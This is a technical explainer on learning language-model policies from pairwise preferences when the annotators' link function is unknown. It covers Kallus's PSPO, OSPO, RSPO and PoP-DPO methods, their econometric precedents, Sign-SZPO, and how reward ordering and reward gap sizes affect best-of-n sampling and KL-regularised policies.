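The second step rules out cubing the index, for example. An unrestricted link could undo the cubing by taking a cube root, so the choices would look the same. But if three responses have scores of 0, 1 and 2, the gaps between neighbours are both 1 and the gap between the first and last is 2, so the cubed gaps are 1, 1 and 8. These can't be differences between single scores for each response, because the first two would have to add up to the third.

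The argument requires at least three possible responses to a prompt. With two, it shows only that m(−u) = −m(u), which leaves the relative sizes of gaps on different prompts undetermined. The argument also requires gaps of many sizes. The four responses above determine the link at gaps of one, two and three units, but not between them. A prompt with finitely many responses has only finitely many gaps, so the remaining gaps must come from other prompts, which is possible only if all prompts share one link.

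Unlike the earlier result for linear rewards, this argument doesn't require a linear reward or elliptically symmetric feature differences, but the learner has to fit the link.

### PSPO: the best monotone link for every policy

Profiled SPO (PSPO) fits the policy and the link together by maximum likelihood. For each policy, it finds the non-decreasing link that makes the observed choices most likely. It then selects the policy with the highest resulting likelihood.

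Finding the best link for one policy is a solved problem known as isotonic regression, and the pool adjacent violators algorithm gives the exact answer:

1. Compute the index of every comparison and sort the comparisons from lowest to highest.
2. Start with each comparison's own outcome as the estimated probability, 1 if the first response won and 0 otherwise.
3. Wherever an estimate is higher than the one after it, merge the two groups and replace both estimates with their average, weighted by the number of comparisons.
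4. Repeat until the estimates never decrease.

The earlier example with true reward weights (3, 1) shows how this detects a wrong policy. When annotators compared only pairs that differed in one feature, the logistic fit gave weights of 2.20 and 1.39. Suppose they also compare pairs in which the first response is 1 higher on the first feature and 2 lower on the second, and that all three kinds of pair are equally common.

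| Feature difference | First response wins | Index with weights (3, 1) | Index with weights (2.20, 1.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 90% | 3 | 2.20 |
| (0, 1) | 80% | 1 | 1.39 |
| (1, −2) | 80% | 1 | −0.58 |

With the true weights, the win rate rises with the index, so an increasing link fits perfectly and the average log loss is 0.442. With the logistic weights, the third kind of comparison has an index of −0.58 and a win rate of 80%, or 0.58 and 20% with the responses swapped. An increasing link can't fit a win rate that falls as the index rises, so the algorithm merges the two groups and assigns 50% to both. This raises the loss to 0.506, so PSPO rejects these weights.

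These comparisons don't single out the weights (3, 1), however. Weights of (2.5, 1) fit just as well, because PSPO allows the link to be flat between index values of 0.5 and 1. Any positive weights fit if the first is more than twice the second. Narrowing the range requires comparisons with the variety of gaps that the identification proof requires.

With unlimited data, no index can achieve a higher likelihood than the true one. Suppose a wrong index gives the same value to two equally common kinds of comparison, one with η = 0.9 and one with η = 0.5. The best single forecast for both is 0.7, which has a log loss of 0.611, compared with 0.509 for separate forecasts. The true index, t*, never gives the same value to comparisons with different η. Another index can match its likelihood only if η never decreases as that index rises. By the identification argument, such an index must be proportional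 to t*.

Kallus uses this to prove that PSPO's policy converges to the optimal one as the number of comparisons grows, under conditions that limit the complexity of the policy class. The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence.

In finite data, the best likelihood a policy can reach depends only on the order in which its index sorts the comparisons. A small change in the model's weights usually leaves that order, and therefore the objective, unchanged. The gradient is then zero, as with the 0-1 loss, so gradient descent can't optimize the objective directly. Kallus's practical version alternates between fitting the link by pooling and taking several gradient steps on the policy with the link held fixed. The language-model implementation refits the link every 50 steps.

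### OSPO: a plug-in estimate of the link

Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO) replaces the monotone fit with an ordinary regression. For a policy with index t, let g_t(u) be the probability that the first response wins when the index equals u. We can estimate it by averaging the outcomes of comparisons whose index is close to u, giving the closest ones the most weight. This is kernel regression. The training loop is:

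1. Compute the index of each comparison under the current policy.
2. Estimate the win probability at each index value from the other comparisons, leaving out the one in question so that its label doesn't help to predict itself.
3. Insert these estimates into the log-likelihood and take a gradient step on the policy.
4. Repeat, updating the estimates as the policy changes.

Closeness is relative to the spread of the index, so rescaling the index doesn't change the estimates. For language models, Kallus keeps up to 4,096 recent index values and outcomes in memory instead of recomputing the index for the whole dataset.

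A small error in the estimated link adds little to the expected loss. For a given policy, the true g_t has the lowest expected log loss of any function of the index. The loss is flat at this minimum, so a small error in the estimate raises it roughly in proportion to the square of the error. If the true win rate is 80%, an estimate of 82% raises the expected loss by 0.0013, and an estimate of 81% raises it by 0.0003, about a quarter as much.

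An error in the loss matters only if it favours one policy over another. Let ζ be the size of the regression error, and Γ the rate at which this error changes as the index moves away from the true one. Kallus proves that, with high probability and up to constants, the error in OSPO's learned log-ratios is at most

(1 + Γ)ϱ + Γζ + ζ²,

where ϱ is the part due to having a limited number of comparisons, n. The regression error never appears on its own, only multiplied by itself or by Γ. This is the sense in which its effect is second-order.

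ϱ depends on how flexible the policy class is. For simple classes it shrinks like √(log n/n), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes roughly four times as many comparisons. For richer classes it shrinks like n^(−1/(2+p)), where p is a measure of complexity between 0 and 2. Halving ϱ then takes eight times as many comparisons when p = 1, and close to 16 times as many as p approaches 2.

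Whether the link's contribution is negligible depends on the link's smoothness s, roughly the number of derivatives it has. With a suitable regression method, Γζ + ζ² shrinks approximately like n^(−(2s−1)/(2s+1)). If s = 2, the rate is n^(−3/5), which is faster than ϱ for every class. If s = 1, it is only n^(−1/3), and for simple classes the error in the link dominates. Kernel regression, which Kallus recommends as the practical default, has the slower n^(−1/3) rate if we assume no more than s = 1. The theorem's faster rates require a smoother link and a method that fits local polynomials instead of local averages.

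Kallus also assumes that the link's slope stays above some positive minimum over the range of the index. Where the link is nearly flat, a large change in the reward gap barely alters the choices, so the data contain little information about the size of the gap, and estimating the link can't supply it.

OSPO can't distinguish an index from its negative, because its regression doesn't have to be increasing. With weights (−3, −1) in the example above, OSPO would estimate a 90% win rate for a response with an index of −3, and its loss would be the same as with the correct weights. But the resulting policy would favour the worst responses. PSPO would rule out the reversed weights, because the best non-decreasing link for them is a flat 50%.

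To fix the sign, the developer can check after training whether the first response wins more often when the index is higher, and reverse it if the correlation is negative. Kallus bounds the probability of choosing the wrong sign when the learned index is otherwise close to correct. In the example, the bound is about 1% with 1,000 fresh comparisons, and the actual probability is far lower.

### Econometric ancestors

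Economists developed both methods to study decisions between two options when the distribution of the noise is unknown. *Distribution-Free Maximum Likelihood Estimator of the Binary Choice Model* (Cosslett, 1983) maximises the likelihood over the parameters of the utility function and all possible noise distributions, and proves that the estimates of both are consistent. PSPO applies the same principle with a policy in place of the utility parameters.

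*Efficiency Bounds for Distribution-Free Estimators* (Cosslett, 1987) derived lower limits on the variance of estimators that assume almost nothing about the noise. *An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator for Binary Response Models* (Klein and Spady, 1993) introduced an estimator that reaches the limit for binary choices. In the paper's simulations, this estimator was only modestly less precise than maximum likelihood with the correct noise distribution. It is the closest precedent for OSPO, and its performance suggests that not knowing the link may reduce precision only slightly, at least in a small model.

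These methods estimated a fixed list of parameters that economists wanted to know for their own sake. Matzkin (1992), in *Nonparametric and Distribution-Free Estimation*, showed that both the utility function and the noise distribution can be identified without assuming a parametric form for either. Kallus also allows a flexible index but doesn't need to recover it exactly, since many indices give the same policy after recalibration.

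*Indirect Estimation of Semiparametric Binary Choice Models (2014)* describes Klein and Spady's estimator as one of the most cited in the field, but difficult to implement and therefore unattractive for applied work. Neural networks make the optimisation even harder.

### What the guarantees require

The most demanding condition is that the class of policies contains the optimal one. If it doesn't, choices still follow a single-index model, but no available policy has the right index. Kallus expects each learner to approach the policy that does best on that learner's objective. These policies may differ, and none is necessarily the closest available policy to the optimal one. Kallus proves no guarantee for this case.

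Estimating the link doesn't make up for a limited policy class, as Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter policy shows. That policy can only give its three responses scores of t, −t and 0, and PSPO ignores scale, so it only chooses between a positive and a negative t. If annotators follow a logistic link and compare the first and third responses 10 times as often as each of the other pairs, PSPO's log loss is 0.653 for a positive t and 0.684 for a negative one. PSPO therefore chooses a positive t and ranks the best response, the second, last, as DPO did.

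The guarantees also require coverage. Any two responses that the reference policy could produce must appear together in the data, and not too rarely compared with how often two independent draws from that policy would produce them. Drawing both responses in each comparison from the reference policy meets this condition. Otherwise, Kallus suggests giving more weight to pairs that are too rare in the data, but this only works for pairs that appear at least once. In the one-parameter example, this weighting makes the three pairs count equally, and PSPO then puts the best response first. DPO does too when the pairs count equally, so the improvement comes from the weights rather than the estimated link.

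Finally, the theorems assume that the learner finds the best policy for its objective. Unlike DPO's loss, neither method's objective is convex in the policy's log-ratios, and Kallus describes PSPO's as rough. To train reliably, the language-model versions of both methods clip extreme probabilities and mix 5% of a logistic curve into the fitted link, because the fitted link alone is often too flat to provide a useful gradient. The practical methods therefore still partly assume a link.

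As a simpler alternative, Kallus suggests training an initial policy, estimating the link once from its index, and then training again with that link held fixed. The second stage would be much like DPO with the estimated link in place of the logistic. But its accuracy would depend on the initial policy, and Kallus leaves the analysis to future work because PSPO has no known rate of convergence.

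## Methods that use only order information

Under any increasing link, a larger reward difference gives a higher preference probability. A method that uses only the order of these quantities therefore does not need to assume or estimate the link. It can check the order of the two responses within each comparison, or rank comparisons by how strongly annotators favour one response.

### Signs within each comparison

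The simplest approach is to minimise the 0-1 loss directly, by choosing the policy whose score differences agree in sign with the annotators' choices as often as possible. Economists call the result the maximum score estimator, which Charles Manski introduced in 1975. Kallus explains that each comparison can have its own link function, as long as the better response wins more than half the time. For example, annotators could judge code more carefully than poetry.

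Methods that use only the sign of a reward gap cannot recover its size. Two sets of rewards that put responses in the same order have the same accuracy on any dataset, even if their different spacing leads to different policies.

Linear rewards are an exception. If the feature differences cover every direction, two weight vectors that point in different directions order some pairs differently, so only positive multiples of the true weights give every pair the correct sign. A more flexible model can change the sizes of its scores without changing any sign, and Kallus doubts that maximum score can identify the best policy in such a class.

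Learning from signs is also slow. Even for linear rewards, the error shrinks like n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons. If the link is smooth, replacing the step in the 0-1 loss with a steep smooth curve gives a faster rate. Using the logistic loss in place of the step gives DPO.

### Ranking comparisons against each other

Kallus's third method, Ranking SPO (RSPO), orders the comparisons themselves, using the same index as PSPO and OSPO. A good index should be higher for a comparison in which the annotator preferred the first response than for one in which the annotator preferred the second. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that this holds when one comparison of each kind is chosen at random, counting a tie as half.

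There is a simpler form if the link is symmetric, meaning that Φ(−t) = 1 − Φ(t). Let u_i be the index of comparison i with the preferred response listed first. Listing it second changes the sign, so

AUC = P(u_i + u_j > 0) + ½ P(u_i + u_j = 0)

for two independent comparisons i and j. Maximum score instead maximises P(u_i > 0), which involves one comparison at a time.

Suppose the careless annotators from the earlier examples compare three responses with rewards A = 3, B = 1 and C = 0. A beats B 88.6% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. A policy that wrongly scores B at 2 still orders every pair correctly, so its accuracy is 86.2%, the same as with the true scores. But it makes the gap between B and C larger than the gap between A and B, although annotators are more certain about A and B. If all three pairs are equally common, this error lowers the AUC from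 88.4% to 86.5%.

The true index always has the highest AUC. If the first response wins with probability η in one comparison and a smaller probability η′ in another, the probability that it wins only in the η comparison is η(1 − η′), and the probability that it wins only in the other is η′(1 − η). The former is larger by η − η′, so the AUC is higher when the η comparison has the higher index. The best index therefore sorts comparisons by η, and the true index does this because the link is increasing.

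Another index can match this AUC only if the true index is a non-decreasing function of that other index. The identification argument for PSPO then implies that the other index is a positive multiple of the true one, provided the data contain enough different gaps. The three responses above don't provide enough, since scoring A at 10 instead of 3 leaves the order of the gaps unchanged. Unlike OSPO, RSPO distinguishes an index from its negative, because reversing every score would turn an AUC of 88.4% into 11.6%.

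Unlike maximum score, RSPO requires the same link function for all comparisons. For example, if a response with a reward 1 higher wins 90% of the time for code but 60% for poetry, maximising the AUC makes the reward difference look larger for code, even though it is the same for both.

### How much data ranking needs

Kallus proves that when the AUC is close to its maximum, it falls short by at least a constant times the squared distance between the learned index and the nearest positive multiple of the true one. The distance is squared because small errors in the index only swap the order of comparisons with similar preference probabilities, so halving the errors roughly halves both the number of swaps and the amount each one lowers the AUC. The theorem assumes that the link is neither flat nor vertical anywhere in the relevant range, and that the index values are spread out rather than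 concentrated at a few points.

For linear rewards, ranking the comparisons, as RSPO does, gives an error that shrinks like n^(−1/2), so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Halving it with maximum score takes eight times as many, because that method compares each index value only with zero. RSPO compares each index value with many others, which averages out the jumps in the objective.

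The advantage over other methods disappears for flexible policies. RSPO and OSPO have the same guaranteed rate for simple policy classes if OSPO estimates its link well enough. But Kallus describes a richer class for which OSPO's guaranteed error shrinks as n^(−1/4) and RSPO's as n^(−1/12), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the guaranteed error would take 16 times as many comparisons with OSPO and 4,096 times as many with RSPO. These rates are upper bounds on the error, so RSPO may do better in practice.

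### Pairs-of-pairs DPO

Like accuracy, the AUC is a step function of the scores, so gradient descent can't maximise it. Kallus replaces the step with the logistic loss and calls the result pairs-of-pairs DPO, or PoP-DPO. With β = 1, the two objectives are:

- DPO: Σ_i log(1 + e^(−u_i))
- PoP-DPO: Σ_i Σ_j log(1 + e^(−(u_i + u_j)))

A batch of B comparisons gives B² terms with little extra computation, because each comparison's index needs to be computed only once. When i = j, the term is the ordinary DPO loss with the score difference doubled. In the other terms, which ordinary DPO doesn't have, a confident correct prediction on one comparison can offset a small mistake on the other.

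### Which losses are consistent for AUC

Researchers have studied this problem under the name bipartite ranking, where a model should score positive items above negative ones. Here the items are comparisons, and a comparison is positive if the annotator prefers the first response. Gao and Zhou (2012) prove in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* that classification calibration is necessary but not sufficient for a loss on pairs of items to be consistent for AUC.

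Calibration isn't enough because each item has only one score, so the differences between items' scores must add up. The same constraint caused trouble for responses, and here it applies to comparisons. For example, the hinge loss is calibrated but can still fail to rank one item above another when it should. Suppose three equally common items are positive 30%, 35% and 60% of the time. The hinge loss on pairs of items is lowest when the first two tie, although the second should rank higher, and the third scores 1 above them. Separating the first two would bring the second closer to the third, which would add more loss than the separation removed.

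Gao and Zhou also show that a convex loss is consistent for AUC if it is differentiable everywhere, never increases and has a negative slope at zero. The logistic and exponential losses meet these conditions, as does a hinge loss with its corner rounded off, however slightly.

The logistic loss has a further property. For two items with probabilities η and η′, the ideal score difference is

log(η/(1 − η)) − log(η′/(1 − η′)).

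Under the pairwise logistic loss, the best score difference for two items is the difference between their log-odds, so scoring every item by its log-odds minimises the loss on every pair at once. Gao and Zhou use this to prove that the AUC falls short of its maximum by at most twice the square root of the excess pairwise logistic risk.

Agarwal (2012) shows in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* that a loss on single items can also control the AUC. A loss is strongly proper if, for some positive λ, forecasting q when the true probability is η adds at least (λ/2)(q − η)² to the expected loss. The logistic loss satisfies this with λ = 4, by Pinsker's inequality. Agarwal first shows that the AUC shortfall is at most the average error in the forecasts divided by p(1 − p), where p is the share of positive items. Strong properness then bounds the average error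 by a constant times the square root of the excess risk.

In preference data, p is one half if the developer shuffles the order of the responses. The shortfall in AUC is then at most 2.83 times the square root of the excess logistic risk, so an excess risk of 0.0001 lowers AUC by at most 2.8 percentage points. This bound applies to the ordinary DPO loss. With an unrestricted index, DPO would rank comparisons correctly even without pairs of pairs.

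### From the surrogate to the policy

As the paper points out, Kallus's theorem for RSPO concerns the exact AUC and doesn't apply to PoP-DPO, which uses a surrogate. A guarantee for a surrogate takes two steps. First, an excess surrogate risk of ε limits the AUC shortfall to order √ε. Second, the squared index error is at most a constant times this shortfall, so the index error is at most of order ε^(1/4). Halving this bound requires reducing the excess risk by a factor of 16. Both steps use worst-case bounds, and Agarwal proves a better exponent for the first under low-noise conditions.

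A more serious problem lies in ε itself, because these theorems measure excess risk against all functions, including those that give every comparison its own index value. The best such function assigns each comparison its log-odds. Unless the link is logistic, a policy with one score per response can't match the log-odds for all gaps, because of triangle-curl. The excess risk then can't reach zero, even if the class contains the best policy. The true index still maximises the AUC, but it may not minimise the logistic surrogate.

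In the earlier four-response example, A and B are rarely compared directly. To maximise the exact AUC, an index must be highest for A against X, the most one-sided pair, and positive for the favoured response in all four pairs. The true rewards meet these conditions, and any index that meets them ranks A above B, however rare the direct comparisons are. Maximum score also recovers the correct order.

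PoP-DPO wrongly ranks B above A, as DPO does. Without the rare direct comparisons of A and B, both methods fit the log-odds of the other three pairs exactly, so they learn the same scores. PoP-DPO needs about 9.5 of these comparisons for every 100 of each other pair to correct the order, while DPO needs 7.8. In this example, ranking pairs of pairs therefore makes the logistic loss slightly less robust to the wrong link.

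A different surrogate can avoid the problem. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^u), is symmetric, which means that its values at u and −u add up to a constant. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) proves that a symmetric, non-increasing loss with a negative slope at zero is consistent for AUC. For two comparisons with probabilities η and η′ and an index difference of α, the expected sigmoid loss is

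η′(1 − η) + (η − η′)/(1 + e^α).

If η is larger, this keeps falling as α grows. Scaling up the true index therefore brings the loss towards its minimum on every pair of comparisons at once, whatever the link. Recalibrating the policy to the divergence budget afterwards removes the extra scale. But the sigmoid loss isn't convex, and it is almost flat for large scores, so a model that starts with large scores of the wrong sign gets little gradient to correct them.

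### Improving a policy from signs alone

In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying use signs in another way. Their algorithm doesn't learn a score for each response. It makes a small random change to the policy, asks annotators whether the result is better, and moves towards or away from the change. The setting is reinforcement learning, where a trajectory is one complete attempt at a task. For a language model, it would be one response to a prompt. With policy parameters θ, each iteration has five steps:

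1. Draw a random direction v from a normal distribution and create a second policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ sets the size of the change.
2. Generate N pairs of batches, with D trajectories from the current policy in one batch and D from the changed policy in the other.
3. For each pair, ask an annotator which batch has the higher average reward.
4. Take a majority vote over the N answers.
5. Move θ a small step along v if the changed policy wins the vote, and along −v if it loses.

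For a small change, the difference in average reward is approximately μ times the inner product of v with the gradient. The sign of this difference shows whether moving along v or −v increases the average reward. Any single step may be far from the steepest direction, but the average step is a multiple of the normalised gradient.

The link affects how many votes the algorithm needs. If the better policy wins 55% of individual comparisons, the majority of 101 votes is correct about 84% of the time. A link that is steeper at zero makes each vote more reliable. The algorithm does not use the link's formula, unlike methods that convert win rates into reward differences.

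### What a majority vote can get wrong

Voting removes random errors, but it can't help if the better policy loses most comparisons. In an example from Zhang and Ying, the current policy always earns a reward of 1. The changed policy earns 2 in some trajectories, and in the rest it earns 5 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. If it earns 2 in 10% of trajectories, its average reward is 1.1, so it is better. But annotators who always choose the trajectory with the higher reward prefer it only 28% of the time, and more votes would make the wrong verdict more certain.

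The outcome depends on the link. Annotators with a standard logistic link still prefer the changed policy only 44% of the time. Under a link that is linear over the whole range of rewards, the better policy always wins the majority vote, because the average preference depends only on the average reward difference.

This is why the algorithm compares batches. With batches of 100 trajectories, annotators who always choose the batch with the higher average reward would favour the changed policy about two-thirds of the time. Zhang and Ying define distinguishability, ε_D, as roughly the smallest difference in average reward that comparisons of batches of size D can reliably detect. It shrinks at least as fast as H/√D, up to logarithmic factors, where H is both the trajectory length and the highest possible reward. People may find it hard to judge the average quality of 100 trajectories, and Zhang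 and Ying acknowledge that this makes small batches preferable.

### The convergence guarantee

After T iterations with a suitable μ, the expected size of the gradient at a randomly chosen iterate is at most of order

√d · (√(H/T) + 1/(√Φ′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D),

ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of policy parameters and Φ′(0) is the slope of the link at zero. The three terms come from having a limited number of iterations, votes and trajectories per batch. Halving the voting term takes 16 times as many votes. The choice of μ involves a trade-off, since a large change makes the linear approximation inaccurate and a small one produces policies that annotators can't tell apart.

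A small gradient means that the policy is nearly stationary, so no small change would improve it much, but it could still be a poor local optimum. The bound is also weak for large models because of the factor √d, which is about 77 for a policy with 6,000 parameters and about 32,000 for one with a billion.

The algorithm needs new judgements at every iteration because it must compare policies that didn't exist before. A developer who has only a fixed dataset of comparisons can use RSPO or DPO, but not this algorithm.

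### Tests on simulated robots

Zhang and Ying tested the algorithm on HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated robots that learn to move forward. The policies had about 6,000 parameters and started as imitations of an expert. In each of 1,000 iterations, 101 simulated annotators compared one pair of trajectories. Their link was either logistic or linear with a cutoff at 0 and 1. ZPG, an earlier method by the same researchers, estimates the size of reward differences. Like online DPO and the reward-model baseline, it assumed a logistic link. The evolution strategy assumed no link and kept whichever policy the annotators preferred.

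The table shows the average final reward over 50 runs:

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

ZPG was slightly ahead when its assumed link was correct. Under the linear link, ZPG lost 22% of its reward on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost 3% and 2%. This comparison is the most informative because the two methods explore in the same way and differ mainly in whether they use the size of the estimated difference or only its sign.

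The other drops are harder to attribute to the wrong link. The evolution strategy lost 22% on Hopper even though it assumes no link, so something else about the linear annotators may have made learning harder. These annotators were less sensitive to small differences, because the linear link's slope at zero was a third lower than the logistic link's for HalfCheetah and a fifth lower for Hopper. The reward-model baseline performed so badly under the correct link that its results are weak evidence about the effect of a wrong one.

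In a small grid world with random transitions, Sign-SZPO did about as well as the best baselines under a logistic link. Under a linear link, ZPG reached a similar final reward to Sign-SZPO but took longer, and online DPO ended up with a worse policy. On CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, the policy improved faster with more trajectories per update, over a tested range of 1 to 64.

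### Comparing the methods on fixed datasets

Kallus compared DPO, PSPO, OSPO and RSPO on fixed datasets, using PoP-DPO to implement RSPO. In the simulation, each prompt is a vector of 20 random numbers and has ten possible responses, which the reference policy chooses with equal probability. The rewards come from a randomly chosen neural network with the same architecture as the trained policies, so the policy class contains the best policy. The annotators' link is the average of two shifted logistic curves described earlier, with a shift s ranging from 0, which makes the link logistic, to 1.5. Kallus trained each method on 1,000 comparisons, repeated this 1,000 times, and measured the average reward at a KL divergence of 0.2 from the reference policy.

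All four methods did well when the link was logistic. As the shift s increased, DPO's reward fell. RSPO's reward held up better at small shifts but also fell at larger ones, which Kallus attributes to the method's logistic surrogate. OSPO had the highest reward at every shift, and PSPO's was lower but stayed roughly level as the link changed. In this simulation, OSPO and PSPO, which estimate the link, were more robust to large departures from the logistic than the practical version of RSPO, although RSPO was meant to avoid relying on a logistic link.

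The language-model test used Qwen3-0.6B after brief fine-tuning. For each of 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, Kallus generated two responses of up to 128 tokens and scored them with a separate reward model. Simulated annotators chose between them using the same family of shifted links. The methods performed similarly under the logistic link. As the shift grew, DPO's reward fell, while the other three methods held up better. Of those three, RSPO was the most stable and OSPO and PSPO were noisy, which reversed the simulation result.

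Kallus calls the experiment small and recommends reading it only qualitatively. Each method trained for 25 updates of 16 comparisons, so it used 400 of the 5,000 comparisons. PSPO refits its link every 50 steps and could have done so at most a couple of times. Kallus ran four replications and evaluated each policy on 64 prompts, all from the set that supplied the training data. The same reward model generated the preferences and scored the results. This isolates the effect of the link but does not show whether people would prefer the trained model's responses.

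The shifted link may also have been too close to logistic to test DPO's assumption well. Kallus rescaled the reward differences to have a standard deviation of 1 and used less steep curves than in the simulation. With a shift of 1.5, the largest in the simulation, the better response would win 65% of the time at a difference of 1 and 80% at a difference of 2. A logistic link with every reward difference multiplied by 0.67 gives 66% and 79%. Recalibrating the policy removes any effect of that scale, so DPO's assumption would be nearly correct at shifts of this size. DPO's lower reward could then be due more to noisier choices, or to chance across four runs, than to the shape of the link.

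## Whether a correct ordering gives a good policy

With a calibrated loss and balanced comparisons, a developer can get responses in the right order under any increasing link. That is enough to pick the best of several finished responses. The relative sizes of the reward gaps also matter for training a policy, because the probability a policy gives each response depends on how far apart the rewards are. Recovering those sizes takes more varied data and a more complicated method, such as one of Kallus's.

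### Choosing among finished responses

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to be order-consistent, meaning that it ranks any two responses in the same order as the true reward. The learned reward is then a strictly increasing function of the true reward, so the same response maximizes both.

A correct ordering is enough for best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose there are three possible responses, the language model is equally likely to write each one, and n is 4. The reward model picks the best response whenever it appears, which happens 80% of the time. It picks the middle one 19% of the time and the worst 1%. These figures are the same whether the rewards are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 10. Razin, Wang and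 colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

A nearly perfect ordering may still give a bad policy. If a reward model ranks 500 responses correctly except that it puts the worst one first, it gets 499 of the 124,750 pairs wrong. Its accuracy is 99.6%, but best-of-500 sampling returns the worst response.

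Sun and colleagues also prove that a model that agrees with annotators will mostly agree with the true reward, but the guarantee is weak and needs very reliable annotators. If annotators are right at least 97.4% of the time on every pair, and the model agrees with 99.5% of their judgements, the theorem guarantees an accuracy of about 70%. Adding the two error rates gives a total error of at most about 3%, which guarantees an accuracy of about 97%.

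### Classifiers as reward models

If only the order matters, the reward model doesn't have to predict choice probabilities. Sun and colleagues therefore replace the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier. They label the preferred response in each comparison a win and the other a loss, then train the classifier to predict the label from a single response and its prompt. They use the predicted log-odds of a win as the reward.

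An unrestricted classifier learns each response's average win rate. Ranking by win rate, as the Borda count does, gives the right order under any increasing link if annotators compare every pair equally often. But the classifier doesn't adjust for the strength of a response's opponents. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats D 90%, and annotators compare only these three pairs, equally often. The Bradley–Terry model ranks the four responses correctly. The classifier puts C first, because C wins 65% of its comparisons and A wins only 55%.

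Sun and colleagues compared the classifiers with Bradley–Terry in over 12,000 runs. They used six language models (three open models and a fine-tuned version of each), two sets of prompts, and between 5,000 and 40,000 comparisons. An existing reward model supplied the preference labels, with error rates from 5% to 38%. Each trained reward model then picked the response it rated highest out of 500 for every test prompt, and the existing reward model scored those picks. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as the error rate rose, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

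The simulated annotators in every run followed a logistic link, which is the link the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so these results don't show that classifiers do better when the link is unknown. The classifiers' advantage must have another source, perhaps the way each method handles noise in a limited dataset. The experiment also couldn't have detected any harm from wrong reward sizes, because best-of-500 selection depends only on the order of the rewards.

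### The same order, different policies

A KL-regularised policy depends on the sizes of the rewards, not just their order. In the table, the reference policy gives three responses equal probability, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. A learned reward ranks the responses correctly but gives the best one 10 instead of 2.

| Reward used in training | β | Worst | Middle | Best | KL divergence | Average true reward |
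|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 0.27 | 1.58 |
| 0, 1, 10 | 1 | <0.1% | <0.1% | >99.9% | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| 0, 1, 10 | 6.34 | 14.3% | 16.7% | 69.0% | 0.27 | 1.55 |

With β = 1, the exaggerated reward produces a policy that almost always gives the best response. This policy earns a higher true reward, but it moves four times as far from the reference policy as the developer intended. Choosing β to meet a divergence budget, as Kallus does, removes most of the difference. The remaining error in spacing lowers the true reward by only 0.03 here.

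Errors in the size of reward differences can do more harm when a policy has to handle many prompts. The usual training objective averages the reward over prompts, so the policy should depart furthest from the reference where doing so raises the reward most. Suppose two equally common prompts each have two responses, which the reference policy writes equally often. The better response's reward is higher by 4 on the first prompt and by 1 on the second. With β = 2, the policy gives the better response 88% of the time on the first prompt and 62% on the second. If the worse responses have a reward of 0, the policy's average reward is 2.07.

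Suppose a learned reward swaps the two gaps. It still orders both pairs correctly, and the policy diverges from the reference by the same amount, but the average reward falls to 1.69. The reference policy's average reward is 1.25, so nearly half of the improvement is lost. Changing β can't fix this, because it rescales both gaps by the same factor.

A language model also can't adjust its behaviour on each prompt separately. If a change of style raises the reward by 1 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 3 on the other 40%, the average reward falls by 0.6. A developer who knows only which responses are better would approve the change, because it improves most of them.

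Comparisons between responses to different prompts can supply some of the missing information. If both responses to one prompt rank between the two responses to another, the second prompt must have the larger reward gap between its responses. Sun and colleagues tested such comparisons and found that they improved reward models, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. They argue that rewards differ more between prompts, so annotators make fewer mistakes. But their simulated annotator scored all prompts on one scale, while a person may struggle to say whether a poem answers its prompt better than a bug fix answers a different one.

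### Small gaps and slow training

The size of reward differences also affects how fast reinforcement learning improves the policy. In a policy with one adjustable number for each response, the gradient for a response, leaving out the KL term, is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If all the likely responses have almost the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even if the rewards rank them correctly.

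Razin and colleagues relate training speed to reward variance, the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this lower bound 10 times larger. They also show that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast.

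They then trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with several reward models, all normalised to the same scale. One ranked responses in the same order as the true reward, which was itself a reward model, but with smaller gaps between them. It had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11, and training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate models. A reward model trained only on pairs of the policy's own responses had a variance of 0.63 and ordered 66% of such pairs correctly. Over one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations cover only six reward models, one of them built to have high accuracy and low variance, so they may not hold for others.

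The reward model's accuracy mattered more later in training. When Razin and colleagues trained policies for longer, the true reward levelled off sooner with inaccurate reward models than with accurate ones, and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward while diverging less from the starting policy.

### DPO's order and the policy's own order

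In DPO, contextual preference accuracy measures the order of the scores, which are relative to the reference policy, but the policy's own order depends only on its probabilities. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 1% and the other 20%, and training changes these to 4% and 16%. The DPO scores are in the right order, but the policy is still four times as likely to give the worse response.

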